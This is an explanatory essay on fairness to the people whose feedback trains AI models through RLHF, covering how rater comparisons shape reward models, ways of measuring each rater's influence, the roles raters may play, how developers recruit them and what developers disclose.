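# Fairness to the people whose feedback shapes AI models

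## How does one person's feedback change a model, and what would be unfair about it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it mostly for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text in reply to a written request (the prompt). The people who judge the answers are called raters, annotators, labelers or crowdworkers. Their judgments help determine how a model answers everyone who uses it, but some people have more influence than others. Some raters judge far more answers than others, developers discard some people's work, and most people affected by a model never judge an answer. Whether developers treat all these people fairly is a separate question from whether the model's answers are fair.

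A language model begins with pre-training, which adjusts it to predict the next word in a vast body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of a model at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name, followed by fragments about the governor of Florida and plant breeders' rights. A model with further training gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped. Further training now has several parts, including practice on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the part that deals with tone, style and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define.

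### From one choice to a trained model

The standard method for training a model on human feedback comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how the company used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which gave the model a starting point. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into comparisons, which are judgments that one of two answers is better.

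*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) follows a single comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One answer was "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is wise to check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, perhaps because it was right and perhaps because it was cautious. The comparison does not record the reason, only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

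Developers use thousands of such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number, r, predicting how much raters would like it. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Fitting means finding the scores that make this total, the loss, as small as possible:

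loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

The sum runs over all comparisons. Suppose two answers currently have scores 2 apart. If the rater preferred the answer with the higher score, the comparison adds 0.13 to the sum; if the rater preferred the other, it adds 2.13. Each comparison pulls on the gap between the scores with a strength equal to the probability the reward model gave the opposite choice, which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. The reward model therefore changes little when a judgment matches its prediction and much more when the judgment contradicts it.

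The sum doesn't identify who made each comparison. If one person supplies a thousand terms and another supplies ten, the formula treats all 1,010 alike. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons together is called pooling. It makes sense if all raters share the same underlying preferences and their disagreement is only noise, an assumption that Liu and colleagues spell out. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes raters under this assumption as "interchangeable". When raters' preferences really differ, the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule close to one called the Borda count, though nobody chose it as a voting rule.

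OpenAI took two steps to balance the prompts used to train InstructGPT, but neither balanced the influence of individual raters. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons, and Lambert explains that OpenAI averaged the loss within each prompt so that prompts with more answers would not dominate. The company also accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user ID.

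In the last step, the model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Halpern and colleagues note that when developers set this penalty low, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability from one answer to the other. The effect of a person's feedback thus depends partly on a setting unrelated to that person. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but their loss also adds up the comparisons without accounting for who made them.

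### Three measures of influence

A rater's influence is how much the trained model would change if developers removed or altered that person's feedback. This is hard to observe, so researchers often measure the person's share of the data instead. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of how people's views of fairness affect AI systems, collected new labels to control how much influence each annotator had, because an earlier project had not required its annotators to provide equal numbers of labels.

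Share of the data and change in the model would coincide if every comparison had the same effect, which the loss above already rules out. Retraining a large model without each rater in turn is rarely practical, but there is a way to estimate the result. An influence function measures how fast a fitted model would change if one piece of training data counted for slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, worked out a cheap version for reward models. Their score for a comparison d is

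I(d) = −∇L(validation)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the direction in which the comparison pushes the reward model's parameters, and H describes how strongly the rest of the data limits movement in each direction. ∇L(validation) converts the resulting shift into a change in error on a separate set of comparisons that the researchers trust. Adding up the scores of one rater's comparisons gives a rough estimate of that rater's influence.

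The scores depend heavily on which comparisons are chosen as trusted. A positive score means that a judgment pulls the reward model away from those comparisons, and that judgment may be a mistake or a different opinion. When Min and colleagues took 100 comparisons that their method had flagged in a widely used Anthropic dataset, human annotators found that 47 were mislabeled. That makes the method useful for cleaning data, but a developer who deleted everything with a bad score would also have deleted the 53 comparisons that the annotators did not find to be wrong.

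The third measure comes from the study of elections. A voter is decisive when changing their vote would change the outcome, and in 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed measuring voting power by the probability of being decisive. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) states the assumptions that votes are independent and that each voter is equally likely to choose either side. *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) shows that in yes-or-no votes where all votes have equal weight, the probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of voters. It is one half for three voters and about 8 percent for 101.

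Power in this sense need not be proportional to voting weight, as *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) notes, drawing on Penrose's work. If three people hold 5, 4 and 2 votes and a majority wins, any two of them can outvote the third, so all three have the same power. If one vote moves from the second person to the first, making the split 6, 3 and 2, the first person has a majority alone and decides every outcome.

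This applies directly to RLHF when several raters judge the same pair of answers and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that this practice is common in prominent systems. When developers pool the comparisons instead, there is no vote, so a person is decisive only if their feedback changes which of two answers gets the higher score.

A made-up example shows how far the three measures can differ. Suppose a reward model predicts only whether people prefer brief answers or long ones, and developers fit it to 100 comparisons. Ana gave 40 of them, all for the brief answer, and Ben gave 10, all for the long one. Fifty other people gave one each, 48 for brief and 2 for long. The model predicts that a person will prefer the brief answer with probability 0.88. Without Ana's comparisons the probability would be 0.80, and without Ben's it would be 0.98.

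| | Share of the data | Change in the prediction without this person | Chance of deciding the majority if everyone chose by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 8 percentage points | almost 1 |
| Ben | 10% | 10 percentage points | almost 0 |

Ben has a quarter as much data as Ana but moves the prediction more, because few others share his view and 48 people share hers. The last column treats Ana's 40 comparisons as a block that falls one way or the other, and her side wins nearly every time. She also decides the result in the actual data, since long answers would have won by 52 to 48 if she had chosen them all 40 times. If Ben had switched sides, brief answers would have won by more. A developer who promised Ana and Ben "equal influence" would have to say which column's measure of influence they meant.

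### Fairness to raters and fairness of answers

Imagine that a developer tests a finished model on every group of users it can identify, and every group is satisfied. One rater later learns that the developer threw away all 300 of her comparisons but kept those of a colleague who had worked just as carefully. Even if no user has grounds to complain about the model's answers, the rater may have been wronged, because the developer treated her and her colleague differently for no reason related to their work.

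People can like a model they had no part in shaping. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers who had produced none of InstructGPT's training data to compare its answers with those of the older GPT-3, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the training labelers did. Satisfaction with a model's answers is poor evidence of who influenced it. The seriousness of a complaint like the discarded rater's depends on what her job was. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who copy the developer's judgment from those who supply evidence and those who have authority to decide.

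The complaint itself, that two similar people got different treatment, has a precise form in computer science. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, were concerned with decisions such as which credit card offer a bank shows to whom. Their principle, now known as individual fairness, is that people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. It needs a measure of distance, d(x, y), which runs from 0 for two people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for two who are entirely different. A decision procedure M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and it is fair if, for every pair of people,

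D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the difference between their probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of selection may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

For raters, M could be the decision to hire someone, to keep their comparisons or to give those comparisons a certain weight. What the condition permits then depends on d, the measure of how similar two raters are. If similarity means taking equal care, two careful raters with opposite opinions are close together, and the developer may not drop one of them for her opinions. If it means agreeing with the developer's own answers, the same two raters are far apart, and the condition permits dropping one. Dwork and colleagues saw that finding the right distance was among the hardest parts of their proposal. They wanted it to be public and open to revision, and expected that a regulator or a civil rights organisation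 would often supply it. In RLHF, the designers tend to supply it themselves. Coyne lists agreement with the designers' own reference labels and agreement among raters as the two main ways of checking annotations.

*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the principle to Aristotle's idea of "justice as consistency" and adds that it compares only similar people and gives no guidance on the rest. The principle is also difficult to apply to raters. A bank can give two customers the same offer whatever its other customers do, but Ben's influence came from how few people agreed with him. A developer can guarantee people equal chances of selection or equal weight in the loss, but equal effect on the model is harder to guarantee because it depends on what everybody else says.

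### Why a representative pool is not enough

The more familiar remedy is to recruit a pool of raters with the same mix of sex, age, ethnicity and so on as the population. Dwork and colleagues call the corresponding property of a decision procedure statistical parity, and they give three cases where a procedure has this property but still treats individuals in plainly unfair ways. All three cases also apply to raters.

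Suppose one adult in ten speaks a minority language at home, and a developer makes sure that 10 of its 100 raters do. If it recruits all ten through one university, speakers with no connection to that university have no chance of being chosen, however well they would judge answers. Dwork and colleagues call this subset targeting. The developer might also give everybody a screening test that picks out the best judges in the majority but the wrong people in the minority. Or it might fill the ten places carelessly, get poor work, and cite that record as a reason to recruit fewer speakers of the language next time. In each case the group still has a tenth of the places. Even with that share, one person may supply most of the group's comparisons.

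Fairness to individuals doesn't guarantee group representation either. Dwork and colleagues prove that treating similar individuals similarly guarantees parity between two groups only when the groups are similar under the chosen measure of similarity. If fluency in English counts as relevant, a developer can apply that standard consistently and still end up with a pool that contains hardly any minority speakers.

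### Who has a claim

People who give feedback have the most obvious claim to fair treatment, since a developer can discard or discount work they have already done. People whom a developer turns away have a different claim. They can ask whether the screening test measured something relevant and whether the developer accepted someone much like them.

Far more people are affected by an AI system than are asked for feedback on it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call everyone a system will affect its "stakeholder population" and hold that ideally all their preferences would count. Developers can seldom ask them all, so they must select a smaller group, and everyone else depends on the preferences of people they did not choose. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT's training aligned it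 to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's labelers and researchers.

There are four competing principles for dividing influence in response to these claims. Under equal influence, no person's feedback should be able to change the model more than another's. A second principle would give people influence in proportion to their stakes, so those most affected by the model would have the most say. Equal chance requires that everyone in a population have the same probability of selection. Its best-known relative is sortition, which chooses decision-makers by lottery, usually with quotas that make the group resemble the population. The principle of expertise would give more influence to people who judge better. Developers could identify them by their qualifications or use reliability weighting, which gives a rater's judgments more weight when they appear more accurate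 or consistent.

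## Are raters meant to copy the developer, supply evidence or decide?

How much influence a rater can fairly demand depends on what the developer wants from her. Suppose she marks an answer as harmless and the developer's staff think it is harmful. They could correct her, treat her view as a reason to reconsider, or accept her decision even though they disagree. Coyne calls the rater's roles in these three cases extension, evidence and authority, and argues that each requires running the project differently.

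| Role | Whom to choose | A typical question | How to check the work | How to combine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare it with the designers' own labels or with other raters | Take the majority's choice |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Compare raters with one another | Take the majority's choice |
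| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither comparison is suitable | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither comparison is suitable | Use a fair voting rule, perhaps majority rule |

### Extension

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to answers that the designers have no time to judge. If the designers think a rater got one wrong, they have no reason to defer to her. Disagreement among raters counts as noise, and a rater who disagrees too often counts as bad at the job.

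A rater who loses the job for that reason can't complain that she was denied influence, because the developer never offered her any. Coyne thinks demands for a representative pool of raters are misplaced here, and would expect the pool to resemble the designers. The rater can still complain as a worker, for example if the developer withheld her pay, never explained the standard, or kept a colleague with the same record.

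OpenAI's InstructGPT project is Coyne's main example. Ouyang and colleagues said "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also chose contractors partly because they agreed with the researchers. They told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

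The remark about the researchers' preferences is one of four caveats, however. The others are that the training also reflected the contractors' preferences, that it reflected those of the customers whose prompts OpenAI used, and that these customers did not represent everyone affected. Ouyang and colleagues described whose views had shaped the model, but said they were not claiming that researchers, contractors or customers were the right source of preferences. The remark therefore does not defend extension as the right role for raters.

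Pure extension is also hard to achieve, because raters hired to copy a developer's judgment can end up with influence that nobody meant to give them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines what happens when raters apply a set of principles to two answers. The principles settle the choice if they all favour the same answer, but if they conflict, or if none favours either answer, the rater's own preference decides. InstructGPT's contractors worked from written instructions and "their best judgment". To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so where the instructions ran out, one person's preference could enter the data without being checked against anyone else's.

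### Evidence

A rater who supplies evidence gives the designers a reason to change their minds. The qualities that make her a good source depend on whether her evidence is about facts or a community's views.

Condorcet's jury theorem justifies majority voting on questions of fact. If each of 11 raters has a 70 percent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 92 percent of the time. The advantage shrinks if raters tend to make the same mistakes, and adding raters makes the majority less accurate if each is more likely to be wrong than right. When the question is what a community thinks, the disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. If 60 people in 100 find a joke offensive, the accurate record is 60 percent, and labeling the joke "offensive" leaves out the other 40 people.

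If a developer excludes someone who has relevant knowledge, that person may suffer what philosophers call epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a source of knowledge. Coyne draws on the argument that people in a particular situation can often foresee harms that outsiders miss. A pool meant to identify such harms needs a wide range of people, but it doesn't need to represent groups in proportion to their size. On a factual question, an outvoted rater has little to complain about if the majority was more likely to be right. If the question is what a community thinks, a group missing from the pool can object that the developer has misdescribed the community, and an outvoted rater can object if the developer records only the majority's opinion.

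Coyne places an early Anthropic project under this heading. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote of helpfulness and harmlessness that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They selected crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking.

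The classification fits Bai and colleagues' work only loosely. They wanted to find out whether their training methods worked, which required somebody's preferences but not necessarily good evidence about anything. They guided the crowdworkers by telling them that lying isn't helpful, giving them detailed examples of good and bad answers, and discussing difficult cases with a select group on Slack. They also wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models ought to behave. One possibility they raised was an independent organisation that would collect preference data and give a wider set of stakeholders a say in how it did so, which is closer to giving people authority to decide.

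### Authority

If raters have authority, their judgments count because of who the raters are. The developer has a reason to act on those judgments even if it thinks they are mistaken, much as a losing candidate has a reason to accept an election result. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have this authority. A group might, but only if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to its authority. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions are more than advice.

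Exclusion is most serious when raters decide, because their right to decide depends on their having been chosen fairly. A person who could never have been selected can say that the developer treated her as less than an equal. An outvoted member has a weaker complaint if the voting rule was fair and she can hope to be in the majority on other questions. Members of a permanent minority can't hope for that. Coyne notes that some philosophers doubt majority rule and that giving minority groups extra weight may be justified.

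One of Coyne's examples of authority is jury learning, a 2022 research method that models each annotator separately. The method makes it explicit which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportions, but the developer still chooses them.

One objection to treating raters as a legislature is that they are hired workers who answer to their employer, and the public did not elect them. Coyne replies that those who hold power can create bodies independent of them, as governments do when they set up arm's-length agencies. A developer could choose the values at issue and the voting rule, then let the raters vote without interference. Some philosophers also argue that a country should choose its legislators by lot. If they are right, fair random selection can give a group some authority without an election.

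The reply shows only that raters could have authority. An independent agency usually has legal protection against the government that created it, whereas a contractor whom the developer can drop at short notice has none. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors' preferences were influenced by the instructions, by who gave them, and by being paid for the work. Coyne concedes that developers seldom give explicit consent. For the comparison with an agency to hold, a developer would at least have to promise publicly to follow the result and not to remove raters for their opinions.

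### Mixing the roles

Raters cannot both copy the developer's judgment and have the authority to decide. If a developer draws 100 people by lottery, drops the 30 who disagree with it most, and announces that the public has decided, the developer has largely chosen the verdict, even if the other 70 are sincere. Coaching people with worked examples or overruling them afterwards also removes the independence that gave the group its claim to decide.

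Evidence and authority are compatible. For example, we have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Extension and evidence usually conflict, but Coyne allows an exception when the designers want to follow the facts or the community's views. In that case, raters serve the designers best by ignoring the designers' own opinions.

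Coyne describes three failures that result from mixing roles carelessly. The first is self-defeat, in which parts of a project work against each other. For example, a developer might ask about community standards and then remove people who disagree with its staff. Coyne finds a minor case in InstructGPT, where OpenAI tested candidates for agreement with its researchers but also asked them which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech for. This criticism seems too harsh, because Ouyang and colleagues wanted contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, so the question may fall under Coyne's own exception.

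Fragmentation occurs when instructions leave raters unsure of their role. In InstructGPT's final evaluations, raters were instructed to judge whether answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The instructions defined each word at some length, but Coyne argues that a rater would still not know whether to apply company policy, her own sense of the words or her community's. If raters choose different standards, the data combines answers to different questions.

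An experiment on hate speech gives some idea of what raters do in this position. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes projects that apply one written standard from projects that survey different beliefs. The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

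| What the group received | Average agreement within the group |
|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% |

Detailed guidelines brought people close to a single standard, but a short definition did not. The posts that divided the group given the short definition did not differ systematically from those that divided the "personally felt" group. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views even when the question refers to a standard. If raters of chatbot answers behave the same way, vague instructions may produce less of a jumble than Coyne fears. The developer would instead get an unplanned opinion survey of people it hadn't chosen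 to represent anyone.

The third failure, misattribution, occurs when a developer's public account of its raters does not match how it uses them. A company might say that it deferred to experts or the public when it had chosen raters because they agreed with it. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", because some of the blame for a harmful answer appears to pass to the raters while the company keeps control. This is also unfair to the raters, who appear to have made decisions that they did not make.

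Outsiders can rarely check which of these roles raters have. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, studied OpenAI's public technical reports and product documents from 2017 onwards. They concluded that developers disclose too little about RLHF for anyone to judge how well deployed systems reflect a plurality of views. They also found that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, and filter out or merge disagreements. Those practices fit extension, in which raters copy the developer's judgement, much better than authority, in which raters decide.

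### Which role for which question?

Coyne would choose the raters' role mainly by asking what makes an answer right. Raters should supply evidence about the facts when the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as with whether a dose of a medicine is toxic. If the answer depends on a community's attitudes, as with whether a phrase is offensive, they should supply evidence about those attitudes. On some questions, reasonable people go on disagreeing and no standard settles the matter. Evidence can't help there, so raters must either copy the developer's judgment (extension) or decide the answer themselves (authority).

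Companies have property rights in their models and reputations to protect, which favours extension over authority, especially for matters of style such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Extension also keeps responsibility clearly with the developer. Democratic legitimacy favours authority for decisions that greatly affect the public. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but whether the chatbot should take a stance is a political choice in which the public should have a say.

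People disagree about which questions have a right answer. Someone who thinks there are moral facts may regard "harmful" as something raters can detect, while someone else regards it as a community standard or a matter for a vote. Whether an excluded person has been wronged, and how, depends on which kind of question it is, and the developer currently decides that.

One project usually covers several kinds of question, so Coyne's main recommendation is to split the work into separate dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions, checks and method of combining judgments. Helpfulness alone covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. A developer might train staff to judge tone, ask pharmacists about doses, and let a representative panel decide when the chatbot should discuss politics. Bai and colleagues had already collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness,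 though largely from the same kind of crowdworker.

Splitting the work requires more computation, and somebody must still decide how much each quality counts. The qualities can conflict sharply. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one of their two qualities did much worse than chance at judging the other. Coyne answers that a single combined project also weights the qualities, only less openly, and that the weighting can itself be treated as extension, evidence or authority. The choice matters greatly for raters, because a developer that sets the weights alone can give a representative panel full authority over harmlessness and then give harmlessness almost no weight.

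## Who is recruited to give feedback?

People become raters through six main routes: crowdwork platforms, staffing vendors, recruitment of paid experts, volunteer projects, research panels and ordinary use of a product. Each route excludes some people. Some exclusions relate to the work, such as requiring raters of English answers to read English. Others depend on where a person lives or whether she happened to hear about a project.

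### Six routes into the pool

Anthropic collected feedback for the helpful and harmless assistant it trained in 2022 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform where people do short online tasks for pay. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers disclose about this kind of training, the company mainly hired workers who lived in the United States and held the platform's "master" qualification, then picked out the most prolific. This route excluded people who lived elsewhere or were new to the platform, however careful their work.

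Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, has different gaps in who it reaches. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used it to recruit 1,500 people to give feedback. Outside Britain and the United States, Prolific's workers were concentrated in Europe and North America. To stop the busiest countries from filling the places, the researchers ran 33 national studies with quotas. A country with fewer than two eligible workers got no study of its own, and all participants had to speak English.

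Staffing vendors find and manage raters for a developer. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mentions several "data work platforms" that engage its workers but doesn't name the platforms. An applicant rejected by a vendor may never learn which developer's standard she failed to meet.

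Expert work usually requires a credential. Whether that is a fair reason to exclude someone depends on the question. Credentials can also affect pay. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a Meta dataset whose annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their education and country. Two people who compared the same answers with equal care could therefore earn very different amounts.

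Volunteer projects have the lowest formal barriers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people wrote, rated and ranked messages for an open-source chatbot, earning points and leaderboard places instead of money. Volunteers still needed free time and had to know the project existed. The data covers 35 languages, but most of the messages were in English or Spanish. The researchers attribute the amount of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning, so Spanish speakers were more likely to hear of the project than speakers of many other languages.

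For research panels, the researchers approach the people. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about which chatbot answers they preferred. People could not volunteer for the survey. In each country the sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States on race as well. Even with this matching, people who agree to take surveys may hold different views from similar people who don't.

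Users can influence a model without anyone recruiting them. A company can train on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers, or on their choices between two answers. This feedback would come only from people who use the product, let the company train on their conversations and choose to respond. If a business account keeps a firm's data out of training, the firm's employees cannot influence the model through that account, even if they want to.

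Some users have helped shape chatbots by voting on websites unrelated to AI. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons from sites including Stack Exchange and Reddit, where members vote for posts they like, and then on crowdworkers' comparisons. Meta used Stack Exchange data for Llama 2. The voters hadn't applied for this work and probably didn't know about it.

All these projects collected their feedback online, so people without a suitable device and an internet connection could not take part.

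### How the pools compare

The projects from 2022 and 2023 are now history, but they are the ones whose developers published most about their raters.

| Project | Raters | Where they came from | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, OpenAI (2022) | About 40 | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% United States | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test |
| Helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic (2022) | About 30 "select" workers; 115 people in the published data | United States | Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
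| OpenAssistant (2023) | More than 13,500 | Worldwide | Volunteering |
| PRISM (collected in 2023) | 1,500 | Born in 75 countries | Prolific, with quotas |
| Community Alignment, Meta (2025) | 3,603 | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India | A data-labeling platform |

The average rater supplied 2.5 percent of the rankings in a pool of 40 and 0.03 percent of the comparisons in a pool of 3,603. Individual contributions can vary widely around these averages.

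OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 feedback pools were mostly young and highly educated. Chalkidis reports that about 75 percent of OpenAI's contractors were under 35 and about 90 percent had a degree. In Anthropic's pool, about 80 percent were 45 or younger, more than 70 percent had a degree and 68 percent were white.

Much less is known about OpenAssistant's volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues announced a survey on the project's Discord chat channel and received 270 replies, equal to about 2 percent of the volunteers. Respondents varied widely in education and knowledge of AI, but most were men. People who follow a project's chat channel are probably among its keenest members, so the volunteers who didn't reply may have been quite different.

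Kirk and colleagues made more effort to balance their pool. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and asked each person for six conversations with a selection of 21 language models. For Britain and the United States, Prolific could supply samples of at least 300 people each, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. These samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct the differences. The full pool was disproportionately white, Western and educated, partly because the census-matched samples, though more representative of each country, gave the two countries a large share of a dataset meant to cover the world.

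Balancing a pool of annotators after collecting their feedback can bring fairness to groups into conflict with fairness to individuals. Community Alignment includes a subset of 2,215 of its 3,603 annotators, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country. A developer who trained only on that subset would discard the work of the other 1,388, however careful it was.

PRISM and Community Alignment are open research datasets, so they are weak evidence of whom companies recruit for their own products. Chalkidis found that the main developers had not yet put such participatory methods into practice.

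### What developers disclose

Chalkidis read the public documents for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The most recent dated from August 2025. He graded how completely each set of documents answered ten questions, from 0 for no information to 4 for complete information. The questions included how the developer chose its raters and whether it discarded any of their judgments. Only the documents for early GPT, Claude and Llama models contained detailed answers.

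OpenAI gave no further information about recruitment after InstructGPT. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these include collecting comparisons. Meta reported that people who wrote example answers for Llama 2 took tests of grammar, reading comprehension and agreement with its guidelines. It did not make clear how many people made its 1.4 million comparisons or whether they took the same tests. The documents for Gemma and Qwen contained nothing about recruitment.

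Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline, including commercial secrecy, a shift of attention towards new abilities, and developers' increasing use of AI-generated material for training. Meta, for example, wrote that most of Llama 3's training data came from models. Someone who wants to know why she couldn't rate answers for GPT-5 can't tell from OpenAI's documentation whether there was a pool of raters to join.

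Gaps in public documents leave rejected applicants and outside researchers with little information. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's documents in 2026. These gaps don't prove that a developer treated anyone badly, and a survey of public documents can't detect good practices that a company keeps private. Neither survey measures how far companies have replaced general crowdworkers with paid experts, or how much they now rely on feedback from users.

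Research on language technology gives some indirect evidence about experts. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers used a crowdsourcing platform | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Annotators had specialist knowledge of the subject | 19.2% | 37.2% |
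| Paper mentioned whether annotators received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Paper reported training for annotators | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Paper gave annotators' ages | 0.8% | 7.3% |

Crowdsourcing's share fell by almost half while the share of specialists nearly doubled. The size of the change is uncertain because recruitment and expertise were among the hardest details to extract from the papers. On a set of test tasks, the AI model matched the researchers' agreed answers 59 percent of the time for recruitment and 53 percent for expertise. Two people reading the same papers agreed with each other 66 percent of the time for recruitment and 52 percent for expertise. Academic papers also may not reflect how companies recruit, since companies have different budgets and need far more data.

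The audit also shows that even published research discloses details about annotators unevenly. Across the eight years, papers described recruitment for 90 percent of tasks but annotators' language proficiency for only 24 percent. They gave less detail about the tasks most like RLHF, in which people judged a model's output, than about tasks that built datasets. In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist with questions for authors about their annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no large immediate improvement in reporting, which then rose more slowly than before. They warn that their figures may overstate disclosure, because they searched for papers that mention annotation prominently.

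### Does recruitment change the model?

If any competent pool of raters produced much the same model, people left out could still complain of unequal treatment, but their absence would make little practical difference. Kirk and colleagues tested part of this assumption with PRISM by simulating who gets to choose a model. They repeatedly drew a small group from their British or American sample, selected the model that group rated highest on average, and checked how well it suited everyone else.

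Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that others liked less. In the American sample, groups of 100 men generally made worse choices for the population than groups of 100 drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white people did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white. A developer looking only at average satisfaction would have missed that loss. No choice could please everyone, since even the most popular model was a participant's favourite only 45 percent of the time when its answer was one of up to four shown.

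This experiment was about choosing among finished models, and training might increase or reduce the differences between groups. The most direct evidence on training comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), for which Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to prompts related to gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

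The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from each group, and GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the results.

| Groups whose feedback trained the models | Quality scored | Average difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
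| White people compared with Black people | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| Women compared with men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |

These differences of roughly 3 to 5 percentage points were statistically significant but modest. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training, about seven times the difference between women's and men's feedback. How the researchers handled disagreement also mattered more than the rater's gender. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than keeping only the majority's view. The larger figures in the study's abstract, such as an 18 percent gap between men and women, describe differences between the raters rather than between the models.

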